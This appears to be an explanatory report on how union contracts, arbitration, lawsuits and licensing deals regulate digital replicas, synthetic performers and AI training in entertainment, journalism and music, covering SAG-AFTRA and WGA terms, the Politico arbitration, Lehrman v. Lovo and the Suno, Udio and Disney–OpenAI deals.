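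| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Replicas during a strike | No specific rule | Barred where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Reason for scanning | None needed | An "articulable business reason" |

The first change fixed a gap in the definitions. A replica counted as employment-based only if the actor physically took part in making it, and as independently created only if she had no job on the film. A studio that hired an actor and then built a copy from her ordinary scenes could have argued that the copy was neither. The drafters had tied the definition to scanning, and within three years the technology had advanced beyond it.

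Supporters of contracts could fairly point out that the parties fixed this quickly, and that a legislature might have taken much longer to notice that a definition assumed a scanner. But the parties had the chance to fix it because their contract was due for renegotiation, and they will now wait longer for the next one. Hollywood agreements usually last three years, but the studios wanted four this time in exchange for better terms elsewhere. If another technique falls outside the 2026 definitions, the studios have no general duty to reopen them before the contract ends.

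The new rule on scripts is tightly drafted. It specifies a document and a date, so a studio cannot rely on a rewrite made after the actor's last day on the scene. This removes much of the discretion from the exception, although somebody will still have to decide how far a line can change before it is no longer "substantially" the same.

The strike rule covers only uses that need the actor's consent, and a use generally does not need consent if it stays substantially as scripted. A studio with a half-finished film might therefore still be able to complete some scripted scenes with replicas during a strike. How much this matters depends on how many of the missing scenes an arbitrator would accept as covered by that exception. The rule is still valuable, because a studio that could freely replace strikers with replicas would have much less reason to settle.

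Requiring a business reason for a scan is a weaker measure. A studio must have a reason it could state, but it does not automatically have to tell the actor what it is. The rule does not limit which reasons are acceptable, so "We may need to fix shots later" would probably be enough. It should still discourage studios from scanning everyone merely because they can, and it lets the union ask why a scan is needed.

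The clearest reversal is in dubbing, where actors went from having no say to having a veto. But which rule applies depends on when filming starts. A film that begins shooting in June 2027 stays under the old rule, even if the studio dubs it in 2028.

The agreement also bars producers from using a child's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sexual activity. Unlike most of the rules on replicas, this ban has no exception for consent. Producers may use fingerprints, palm prints and iris scans only for purposes related to the film or for security. They must limit access to replicas and take commercially reasonable steps to protect them from theft. They stay responsible for a replica after transferring it unless the union approves the new owner.

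### "Significant additional value"

The rules on replicas can be fairly exact because a replica copies a particular actor, who can be asked for consent and paid her daily rate. A synthetic performer copies nobody, so the drafters had no actor to ask and no daily rate to use. In the 2023 agreement, the studios promised only to notify the union before using a synthetic performer in a role that a union performer would have played, and to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". A studio that gave notice and bargained in good faith might have met that standard without paying anything.

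The 2026 terms go further by having producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances". Producers declare that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that value in comparison with both a human and a digital replica, and follow a set schedule for notice and bargaining. The union can arbitrate if a producer departs from the declaration, even though it is worded less strictly than a ban.

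TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that, according to insiders, the two sides did not agree on a definition of the phrase. The wording leaves open whether saving money counts as added value. SAG-AFTRA could argue that a cheaper actor adds value to the studio's accounts but not to the film. A studio could reply that the money it saved on a minor role paid for a better battle scene.

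Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, gave TheWrap examples of the cases he expects. A producer might say that a stunt is impossible for a human, or that the character is itself artificial. If the producer cites danger, the union would ask why a replica of a union performer could not do the stunt. This comparison may be the strongest part of the test. If an arbitrator shares Crabtree-Ireland's view that replicas can do nearly everything synthetic performers can, a producer will struggle to show that only a synthetic performer would work.

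He also expects the procedure to discourage producers. He estimates that negotiation and possible arbitration would take about a month, which a producer has to fit around locations and other actors' schedules. He argues that a company's doubt about the outcome "is itself a deterrent". That is plausible for a television series with a fixed delivery date, but less persuasive for a large film, where a month may be a small part of a schedule that runs for years. The uncertainty is also a risk for the union, because an early ruling that set a low threshold could make the test easier to meet for the rest of the contract.

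Ivy Kagen Bierman, entertainment chair at the law firm Loeb & Loeb, takes a more practical view in the same article. She thinks the clause lets the two sides discuss real projects as the technology develops and will help them agree on more concrete terms in the next contract. Legislatures use open-ended standards for similar reasons, and courts had to decide many cases before terms such as "reasonable care" became usable. The parties to the film clause have at most four years to work out its meaning before they bargain again.

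SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for commercials has a precise rule for synthetic performers. According to DLA Piper (2025), an advertiser that uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human principal on camera must pay one and a half session fees, plus benefit contributions, within 30 days of the first broadcast. A session fee is the basic payment for a performer's work on a commercial. The film studios refused a comparable levy. The language in their agreement is therefore vague more because the two sides did not agree on a price than because a precise rule was hard to draft.

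### Video games and animation

The 2025 agreement for video games measures replica work in a way that is easier to check. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that an employer pays for a replica of an actor's voice by the number of lines the replica generates, with a line defined as roughly ten words. A replica that speaks 600 new words has produced about 60 lines, and two people counting them should get nearly the same number. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must also report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. The film agreement's 2023 terms do not require a similar report.

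This advantage comes partly from the work itself, because voice acting for games already consists of separate lines, while a day of filming includes waiting, rehearsal and repeated takes. But the reporting duty could apply to film too. Producers could show an actor how they estimated her four days, just as game companies show how they counted her lines, and this would partly fix the weak point in the film rule.

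The games agreement also has more detailed consent rules. The employer must disclose whether it will use the replica for "real-time generation", in which a character answers players with newly generated speech, as a chatbot does. It must also disclose whether the replica will have to speak sensitive material such as profanity or racial slurs. An actor who agrees to voice a shopkeeper probably does not expect players to try to make the character swear. Employers must return for consent to most uses in future games, much as film studios do.

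The definitions also differ slightly. In the games agreement, a replica counts as "independently created" if the company makes it by typing a performer's name into a generative AI system, or from recordings made outside the union's contracts. The rules exempt ordinary processing, such as noise reduction and pitch adjustment, as they mostly do in film.

The 2026 television animation agreement adopts the AI improvements from that year's live-action contracts and keeps some terms written specifically for animation performers, according to *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026). The previous contract, which members approved in 2024, was the union's first with AI protections specifically for animation voice actors.

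Members ratified the new animation deal on October 29, 2026. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports the vote as 94.5% to 5.05%. These figures total 99.55%, so one is probably a misprint, but the margin was overwhelming either way. The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030, the same period as the live-action agreement. When one union bargains with the same studios in several fields, both improvements and gaps can spread quickly between contracts. The undefined test for synthetic performers would be one such gap if the animation contract adopted it unchanged.

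### Writers

Screenwriters had a different problem, because a studio can replace some of their work without scanning them or copying their identities. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, therefore concentrated on pay and credit.

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement provides that AI is not a writer and that AI-generated text is not "literary material", the contract's term for the work that writers produce. WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the guild's eastern branch, explains that if a studio gives a writer an AI-generated script, the script does not count as assigned material when the parties work out her pay, or as source material when they decide her credit. Without this rule, a studio could generate a poor first draft in minutes and then hire a writer at the lower rate for a rewrite, though she might have to start again.

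The studio must also tell a writer when it gives her AI-generated material, and it cannot force her to use AI (Henerson, 2026). The disclosure rule matters because a writer who does not know where a draft came from cannot use the rules on pay and credit.

The guild removed the financial advantage of one particular use of AI by fixing how the contract would classify the result, so it did not have to define good and bad uses of a fast-changing technology. These terms protect writers whom the studio hires, but they do not require it to hire as many writers as before.

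The 2026 writers' agreement keeps these protections and runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Its main addition on AI concerns the use of old scripts to train new systems, and the actors obtained a very similar clause.

### Licences to train AI

Studios own large libraries of films and scripts, which AI developers may want as training data. Since a studio normally owns the copyright, it can license the footage without asking the actors, unless their union's contract gives them some control.

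In 2023 the studios agreed to meet SAG-AFTRA regularly to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for using actors' recorded work to train systems that create synthetic performers. The 2026 agreement also requires the studios to notify the union of certain licences and to discuss them if the union asks. This duty is limited, as the wording of the writers' version shows (WGA memorandum of agreement, 2026).

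A studio must give written notice when it licenses writers' work to train a generative AI system if the licence goes to an unaffiliated company, provides for payment to the studio, and covers a system that is commercially available to the public. The clause does not require notice if a studio trains a private system on its own library or licenses the library to an affiliated company. Separate terms entitle the guild, on request, to at least two meetings a year about how studios use AI, but they do not require studios to give notice of a particular training project.

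Even when the clause applies, it gives the guild no power to stop the licence. The duty to notify arises when the studio "grants" the licence, so the guild may not hear of it until after the studio has signed. The clause sets no deadline for the notice. The guild can then ask for a discussion, including about "remuneration, if any", but the studio can refuse to pay anything. The discussion takes place under a confidentiality agreement, so the writers whose scripts are in the library may not learn the details.

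Requiring consent works differently because it changes what happens if talks fail. If an actor refuses to let a studio use her replica in another film, the studio cannot use it without breaking the contract, so it has a reason to improve its offer. If talks over a training licence fail, the licence continues, so the studio has little to gain from offering more, except perhaps goodwill in the next round of bargaining.

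An individual right of consent would be awkward for a library that contains the work of thousands of people, because a single refusal could hold up the licence or force the studio to remove a film. A fixed share of the licence fee, paid into a fund and divided like residuals, would have given the unions something stronger than notice while avoiding most of that difficulty.

The studios did not want to set any such payment in 2026. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* cites people familiar with the writers' talks, who said this was because no studio was about to launch a licensing partnership. Another factor was the end of Disney's partnership with OpenAI, after OpenAI shut down its Sora video generator. The studios' argument has some merit, since a price set before a market exists may turn out badly wrong. But without a set payment, the studios could sign the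 first large licences before the unions have a price in their contracts, as both agreements run until 2030.

Notice does have some value, because training deals are often private and a union that has never heard of one cannot object to it or use it as an example when it next bargains. The writers' 2023 agreement also preserved the guild's ability to challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI, according to DLA Piper (2023), and the 2026 clause preserves the guild's rights under federal labour law to request information.

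## What happens when a union or licence term is broken

The value of these terms depends on what a union can do when an employer ignores them. First, somebody has to notice the breach. The union then files a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the agreement, and the two sides try to settle it. If they fail, an arbitrator holds a hearing and issues a decision, called an award. If the loser refuses to comply, the winner can ask a court to enforce the award.

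### The Politico arbitration

The best public example involving AI comes from the PEN Guild, a union that represents fewer than 300 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Its first contract, which members ratified in 2024, required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

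The arbitrator found that Politico had broken these terms with two products, according to *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a statement from the guild's parent union, NewsGuild. One product, Live Summaries, published AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate without human editing. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, produced 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. No editor reviewed these reports, which cited the journalists' own articles, and some contained what the union calls "glaring errors".

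This breach was easy to notice because the summaries appeared near the top of Politico's homepage, where the journalists could compare them with their own reporting. The guild filed its first grievances in August 2024, the month of the convention. But an employer can normally continue a disputed practice while a grievance is pending, and Politico used Live Summaries again at the debate in October. *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) reports that the hearing took place on July 11, 2025. The arbitrator ruled that November, fifteen months after the first grievances and too late to affect the convention coverage.

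The finding on oversight may not apply to better AI tools, because it was partly about quality and the arbitrator confined his criticism of AI to its use "in these instances". A more accurate tool with an editor checking its output might satisfy the ethical standards. Politico would still have to give notice and bargain if the tool materially affected people's jobs, because that duty does not depend on how good the tool is.

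After the ruling, the two sides spent months negotiating a remedy. In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This was more than the notice clause alone would have guaranteed, because a company that has failed to bargain can often give notice late, bargain, and then go ahead. The union's announcement mentions no payment to the journalists.

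Most of this account comes from the winning side, but management did not publicly dispute the result. Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract. They also said that the company did not plan to be "left behind" on AI (full statement in Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). So the guild got two AI tools removed and won control over how Politico introduces such tools, but Politico can still introduce others.

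### The statutes behind the award

Arbitrators cannot enforce their own awards, so enforcement depends on the courts. The Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 lets unions and employers sue in federal court when the other side breaks a collective bargaining agreement. In *Textile Workers Union v. Lincoln Mills* (1957), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could use the Act to make an employer arbitrate if it had promised to. Together with the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which obliges employers to bargain, this gives a union a legal route from the first demand to the final award.

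Judges rarely reconsider an arbitrator's decision. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, quoting its earlier decision in a union case, explains that the parties "bargained for the arbitrator's judgment", so courts may not review the merits of an award. A court can still set an award aside on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the contract gave. Limited review makes enforcement quicker but mistakes hard to correct. If an early ruling required little of producers who use synthetic performers, for instance, SAG-AFTRA probably could not get a court to correct it.

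The Politico award is good evidence that a private contract can control an employer's use of AI, but weaker evidence that contracts can do so without statutes. The guild wrote the rule and watched for breaches, but Congress had already given it the right to bargain and to go to court if management ignored the arbitrator.

The contract largely determines what an arbitrator can order. In 2025 the *Washington Post* fired the columnist Karen Attiah over social media posts about the death of Charlie Kirk. An arbitrator found that the newspaper had lacked the cause its union contract required, and ordered it to reinstate her with back pay (Fortune, 2026). The case did not involve AI, but it shows how much an arbitrator can order when the contract does not limit the remedy. The replica clauses in the actors' 2023 agreement limit it to money. An arbitrator could make a studio pay for an unauthorised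 replica but could not make it remove the replica from the film, which is a serious weakness for an actor who objects to a scene she never performed.

### The Darth Vader charge

A union can also take a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the 1935 Act. This is useful when an employer has changed working conditions without bargaining but has not clearly broken a term of the contract. The union files a charge, and the agency's staff investigate and decide whether to prosecute. The Board can order an employer to bargain, reverse the change and compensate workers for lost pay, but it can't impose fines.

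SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labor practice charge on May 19, 2025, against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Epic Games that had signed the union's contract for the video game *Fortnite*. The game had introduced a Darth Vader with an AI-generated version of the voice of James Earl Jones, who made the character famous. Carcasole reports in *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice charge over AI Darth Vader in Fortnite* that Jones had agreed before his death to let the company Respeecher use his archived recordings in this way.

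Jones's consent was not in dispute, and SAG-AFTRA said in its statement that it welcomed the right of members and their estates to control digital replicas. Its complaint concerned the other performers who had previously matched Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in video games. They had an interest in the work of imitating Jones's voice, though no claim to the voice itself.

The charge, which relied on the general duty to bargain, was that Llama had replaced union work with AI-generated voices "without providing notice to the union or the opportunity to bargain", as Newsday reported. The law firm Proskauer also describes the dispute as one about process, not the technology. So even if the union had won outright, it might have gained only a negotiation, after which Epic could have kept the voice.

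Employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but it is less clear that they must bargain over every new use of AI, because they have traditionally kept some decisions about the direction of the business to themselves. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, calls the governance of generative AI "an established collective bargaining issue". Unions and employers do now routinely negotiate about it, but that doesn't mean the law requires them to negotiate each time a company changes its software.

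No ruling on the charge or remedy for it appears to be public. Meanwhile, in April 2026, Epic introduced an experimental feature called Conversations, which lets people who build their own *Fortnite* worlds add AI characters that talk to players. Carcasole describes the feature as building on the Vader technology.

Union members have since ratified the video game agreement that Frankfurt Kurnit analysed, so SAG-AFTRA can now rely on detailed AI terms in later arbitrations. But the rules on consent and pay for a replica mainly protect the performer whose voice a company copies. Someone who used to be paid to imitate that voice still depends largely on the union's right to bargain over the work.

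### Two voice actors against Lovo

People who license their voices individually have no union to file a grievance for them, so they usually have to sue. Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the AI company Lovo after they found it selling what seemed to be their voices.

Both had made recordings for anonymous buyers on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the buyer would use his recordings only for a research project, and got one by chat message. Sage's buyer told her that she was reading test scripts for radio advertisements and that the recordings would only be used internally. Lehrman earned $1,200 and Sage $400. They later learned that both buyers represented Lovo. The actors say Lovo used the recordings to make voice clones, which it offered to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

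These facts come from the actors' complaint. Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the federal judge's 60-page opinion on Lovo's motion to dismiss the case, had to presume that they were true. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would amount to a valid legal claim. The results were mixed:

| Claim | Result in July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The chat messages set out the recordings, the price and the limits on use |
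| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | Its protection for a person's voice extends to a digital clone |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived in part | Lovo allegedly sold subscribers broader commercial rights than it could give |
| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo allegedly used part of the recording itself in promotional material |
| Copyright, for training the AI model | Failed, but the actors could amend it | The complaint did not explain how training works |
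| Copyright, for the cloned voices | Failed | Copyright does not stop someone imitating a voice in a new recording |
| Federal trademark law | Failed | The relevant protection covers marks that identify a product's source |
| Fraud | Failed | The claim mostly repeated the contract claim and identified no recoverable loss |

The contract claim survived even though neither side had signed a formal document. New York law requires a signed writing for promises that the parties cannot fully perform within a year, and a permanent limit on using a recording is such a promise. Lovo argued that the chats did not qualify, partly because its representatives had used screen names. Judge Oetken replied that a screen name can serve as a signature, but left open whether these messages were sufficient. Lovo also relied on Fiverr's standard terms, which gave buyers a broad licence, but the judge thought it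 plausible that the actors had overridden that licence in their chats.

Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (right of publicity), takes the case as a reminder of "the hazards of not contracting properly with people you don't employ." Careful drafting would have helped Lovo, but it might have hurt the actors, since a freelancer offered $400 can't easily refuse a form that permits cloning. The actors did well on this point because the buyers answered their questions informally and in writing.

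The New York statute was in some ways more useful to the actors than their contracts. It prohibits the commercial use of a living person's voice without written consent, so they did not need to prove that Lovo had promised them anything. Oetken noted that Lovo's subscribers, who had made no promises to the actors, could also be liable under the statute, although the actors had not sued them.

Neither a contract nor a statute helps somebody who has not noticed the breach. Lovo played Sage's real and cloned voices side by side in a presentation to investors in spring 2020. The actors say they learned what had happened only when they heard a podcast partly narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice, and their lawyers first wrote to Lovo in August 2023. New York allows one year to sue under the Civil Rights Law, normally counted from first publication, even if the person doesn't know about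 it. The claim survived because Lovo's software could keep producing new clips, and each might count as a new publication. A claim over a single advertisement from 2020 would probably have been too late.

The actors filed a new complaint at the end of July 2025, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the claim about training, according to the docket history on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. The hearing was due on June 16, 2026, but did not take place as planned. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) shows that the company filed on May 27 under Chapter 7, the part of American bankruptcy law for liquidating a business. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor, and the judge stayed the case the next day, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026).

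Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities estimate leaves little room for damages to the two actors or the wider class of voice actors they hoped to represent. They may be able to claim a share of the company's assets. But almost seven years after Sage asked what her recordings were for, the stay came before any court had decided whether Lovo broke its promises.

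Bankruptcy would have obstructed a purely statutory claim too, so the case is not evidence that contracts are worse on this point, but it shows why a contract should address who will be able to pay. The actors' 2026 film and television agreement tries to do this to some extent when a replica is transferred to a new owner. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the original studio remains responsible until the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the replica rules in writing, including the union's right to arbitrate. The union has 21 days to respond and cannot unreasonably refuse. Lehrman and Sage, who negotiated by chat message, probably could not have obtained such a term.

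### Damages for a synthetic performer

The 2026 agreement also has an unusual remedy that lets SAG-AFTRA seek damages "not necessarily" limited to what a human would have earned in the role if a studio breaks its commitments on synthetic performers. The remedy covers the notice and bargaining schedule as well as the "significant additional value" test, so the union could bring a case if a studio failed to give notice, even if the synthetic performer might have passed the test.

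Damages limited to wages would be a weak deterrent. Suppose a studio uses a synthetic performer in a role that would have paid an actor $10,000, and the union catches half of such breaches. If the studio pays $10,000 each time it is caught, breaking the rule costs it $5,000 on average, half the cost of hiring the actor. Damages would have to reach $20,000 to eliminate that saving, or $40,000 if the union caught only one breach in four. These figures leave out legal fees and the cost of making the synthetic performer. The clause allows an arbitrator to award damages this large.

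However, it does not require them, and it sets no minimum or formula. Arbitrators usually try to compensate for a loss, not to punish. The union might have to prove a loss beyond the missing wage, and it could not identify a particular actor who lost the work, because the studio never hired anyone for the role. It could argue that the breach harmed the whole membership by reducing future work, but that harm would be hard to quantify. The extra fee in the union's commercials contract is simpler, since an advertiser can calculate it in advance.

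SAG-AFTRA considers the uncertainty itself a deterrent. This is reasonable for a studio that follows the procedure, because it has to announce its plan and defend it under a test with no agreed definition. A studio that gives no notice faces the same uncertainty only if somebody finds out. The clause could therefore discourage some studios from giving notice rather than from using synthetic performers.

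A breach could be difficult to detect. Lehrman could recognise a copy of his own voice, and Politico's journalists could see what appeared on their own homepage. A synthetic performer, by definition, is not recognisable as any real person, so no actor will recognise herself on screen and alert the union. Crew members and visual effects artists would know, and a large studio probably could not hide a synthetic lead for long. A minor character with two lines in a low-budget production would be much easier to miss. The major studios also have to bargain with SAG-AFTRA again in 2030, which gives them a reason to comply beyond the risk of damages.

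There is little evidence so far of what happens when these terms are broken. Two studio sources told TheWrap in 2026 that studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. No arbitration award under the AI terms of the 2023 or 2026 actors' agreement appears to be public. The lack of public awards is weak evidence that studios are complying, because labour arbitration is usually private and many grievances settle before a hearing.

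SAG-AFTRA's reading of its own terms remains untested in public. In its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, the union told members it was confident an arbitrator would read "reasonably specific description" of a replica's use as requiring a specific description. It cited legal precedent on the word "reasonably" and advised anyone offered an inadequate description to contact the union. That advice is most useful before signing, when the actor can still ask for better wording. Afterwards, she would have to rely on an arbitrator agreeing with the union.

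## Licensing deals and the power to bargain

Like an actor, a record label or film studio that licenses its work to an AI company has the most influence over the contract before signing it. A licensor that forgets to ask for a limit may have to go without it until the licence ends. The companies rarely publish their AI licences, so outsiders know them mainly from announcements, court filings and press reports. These sources still give a fair idea of the main terms and who has been able to get them.

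### The terms of a licence

Most licences limit where the AI company may use the material. SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement with Replica Studios, a company that makes digital copies of actors' voices, covered only video games. GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members* explains that the agreement was also limited to scripted lines, so a character that makes up its own replies during play would have needed a separate negotiation. Actors had the right to know which game would use their voice before approving its use, and they could rule out profanity, sexual situations and political or religious content.

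Licensors can only license what they control. In December 2025 Disney announced that users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, would be able to make videos with its characters. The deal left out the voices and likenesses of Disney's actors, according to Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025), so it gave users no permission to imitate the actor who voices a cartoon character. Disney and OpenAI gave the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, assurances about the deal, and the union said it would monitor whether they complied with its contracts and with the laws on voice and likeness.

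The music licences also have to specify whether a song may leave the service that generated it. Under Universal Music Group's deal with the song generator Udio, everything users make stays inside the service, Electronic Groove reports. This protects Universal, because a remix that stays on Udio cannot compete with the original on Spotify. Udio put its existing product into a similar "walled garden" while it built the licensed one, according to the announcement quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). In July 2026, Udio bought software that controls how people can play and copy its streams (Advanced Television, *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform*, 2026).

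Udio's rival Suno allows songs to leave its platform, though it caps the number that subscribers can download each month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Songs made on Suno can also become eligible for distribution through Believe, one of its licensors, and so reach the same stores as ordinary releases, according to Constantin's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026).

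Training needs its own permission, because a company can train a model on a recording without selling anything that sounds like it. Universal's artists can opt in to Udio's platform, which covers both training and remixing. Replica could train AI on an actor's recordings and license the resulting voice to other companies, subject to restrictions. The law firm Lewis Silkin considered permission to make replicas from existing recordings one of the more controversial terms. An actor with a long career may have hundreds of hours of these recordings, all made for other purposes, so the consent clause needs to work well.

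Limits on training are also hard to check. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says the company's newest models, v6, used no data from Universal or Sony. Constantin points out that Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it did use, or how much of them. Without a right to inspect the training records, a licensor may have to sue to verify such statements. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in June 2024, and in September 2026 Suno admitted in a court filing that it had obtained audio from YouTube as training data.

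A licence should also specify how long it lasts and whether the licensor can withdraw early. Replica's agreement set strict time limits on the use of a voice, and an extension required the actor's consent and often more money. SAG-AFTRA said performers could also opt out of continued use "in new works". A released game could therefore keep the voice, which is a reasonable compromise because a developer would be unlikely to pay for a voice that the actor could remove from a finished product.

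Approving each use is practical when one actor lends her voice to one game, but not on a service where fans generate thousands of remixes a day. There, the artist has to approve types of use in advance and rely on software to block the rest. Udio announced that it would use filtering and fingerprinting, which compares the pattern of a sound with a database of known recordings. Such tools can detect a copied chorus, but they are much less likely to detect a mashup that the singer would find embarrassing.

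Payment takes different forms. Disney was to be paid in OpenAI stock warrants rather than cash, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price, so it is worth little if the company does badly. Universal got a legal settlement from Udio and licensed its recordings and songs to the company. It said the licences would bring "further revenue opportunities" for its artists and songwriters (Universal Music Group, 2025). Electronic Groove reports that participating artists will earn money both from training and from what users generate.

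The balance between those two sources of income affects how much each artist earns. Suppose a service has $10 million a year to share among a million songs. If it pays equally for training, each song earns $10. If it pays by use, an artist whose voice appears in 1% of the remixes earns $100,000, and most of the others may earn almost nothing. Constantin reports that the labels also get paid sooner, since they began to earn money from Suno's v6 at its launch, while the artists have to wait for a product that does not exist yet.

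### What happens to the model

The effects of a licence are harder to undo once a model has been trained on the licensed work. A streaming service that loses its rights to an album can delete the files. But training a model adjusts billions of numerical settings slightly in response to everything in the training set, and no single setting contains a particular song. If an AI company deletes its copies of the recordings, the model can still do nearly everything it learned from them.

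The parties therefore have to decide in advance what the AI company must do when the licence ends. The mildest term stops new training but lets the company keep using the existing model. A stricter one also requires filters that block requests for the licensor's artists. The company might instead have to train a new model without the recordings, which is expensive, or withdraw the old one.

Warner Music Group settled its copyright lawsuit against Suno in November 2025 and obtained a commitment that Suno would launch licensed models and retire its existing ones. Suno launched v6 on September 9, 2026, and Brody said the company had trained it "entirely from scratch". Retiring a model takes it away from customers but does not necessarily delete it.

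The same problem will return if Warner or another partner does not renew its licence for v6. The companies do not appear to have said publicly how they would resolve it. A licensor that leaves it unsettled would have to negotiate after the AI company has got most of the benefit of the recordings.

### Where the deals stand

| Deal | Announced | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA and Replica Studios | January 2024 | The initial one-year term has passed |
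| Universal and Udio | October 2025 | Platform due in 2026, still in development that September |
| Warner and Suno | November 2025 | Licensed models launched in September 2026 |
| Disney and OpenAI | December 2025 | Companies began winding down the deal in March 2026 |
| Universal and ElevenLabs | September 2026 | Platform in development |

Warner also settled with Udio in November 2025 and licensed its recordings and songs to the company, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform*. The newest agreement in the table, between Universal Music Group and the AI audio company ElevenLabs, is ElevenLabs' first with a major label. Universal Music Group (2026) says the planned platform will let fans make remixes and "personalized vocal experiences" with music from participating artists. The companies announced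 the platform without a name or release date (ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform*, 2026).

Disney's deal ended because OpenAI gave up the product. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* dates the closure of the Sora app to April 26 and of its API to September 24. Michael Traube, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard, thinks the two companies probably never reached final terms (Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*). If so, the exclusion of actors' voices and faces may have been announced but never binding. The actors would still have had their union contract and the right of publicity, neither of which depended on the deal.

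### Why the labels got good terms

Warner could make Suno retire its models largely because Warner had a lawsuit to drop. Suno needed more than recordings from its licensors, and Brody said that seeing the deals as a way to acquire training data was "the wrong way to think about these partnerships." Ending a copyright claim is worth a lot to Suno because it faces several. The music publisher Round Hill Music is seeking damages from Suno that it says could approach or exceed $1 billion, and has said it does not intend to settle. Universal and Sony were also still suing Suno in September 2026.

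The licensing deals are private contracts, but the labels get their bargaining power from copyright, which is created by statute. Each label's enormous catalogue adds to that power. A single songwriter has the same kind of right over a few dozen songs and far less money to enforce it.

Musicians have interests in their names and voices that a label's copyright claim may not protect. Eight days before v6 appeared, four artists, including the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, asked a court to let them sue Suno on behalf of a wider class. They accuse the company of exploiting their names and likenesses without permission. Opt-in terms let artists like them choose whether to join the new services, but give those who join no say over the price the label negotiates.

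### Advertisers and studios

SAG-AFTRA asked two groups of employers to pay when they use synthetic performers. The two negotiations are the best available comparison of bargaining power because they involved the same union and technology and took place about a year apart.

Advertisers agreed in April 2025 to pay a fee of one and a half session payments plus benefit contributions for commercials that mix synthetic and human performers. SAG-AFTRA told members that the deal would "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers". That claim is overstated, judging by the summary in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025) by DLA Piper, whose lawyers negotiated for the advertisers.

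An actor in a commercial earns a session fee, then further fees as the advertiser keeps running the commercial. With a digital replica, the advertiser owes both. With a synthetic performer, the natural reading of the summary is that the later fees are used only to calculate benefit contributions. Suppose a session pays $800, the later fees come to $2,000 and the contribution rate is 23.5%. A human actor costs the advertiser $3,458, while a synthetic one costs $1,952. If the commercial runs only briefly and earns no later fees, the synthetic performer costs more.

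The agreement also has no fixed charge for a commercial with an entirely synthetic cast. The advertiser and the union must instead negotiate in good faith over a contribution, "if any", to the benefit plans. An advertiser that has replaced one of two actors therefore has some reason to replace the other.

The film studios rejected even a simpler version. The union was expected to ask for a payment into a compensation fund equal to what a member would have earned in the role, an idea known in the industry as the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Two studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. According to TheWrap, studios have always been reluctant to write contract terms for a technology without an established record of use, and this reluctance contributed to the impasse over AI in 2023.

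This explanation is incomplete. A studio that never uses a synthetic performer would never pay the levy, so agreeing to it would have cost nothing in the short run. The studios were more likely protecting their freedom to use the technology later and avoiding a price that the union could raise in every future contract. They instead accepted a duty to notify, bargain and possibly arbitrate, which does not set a price in advance.

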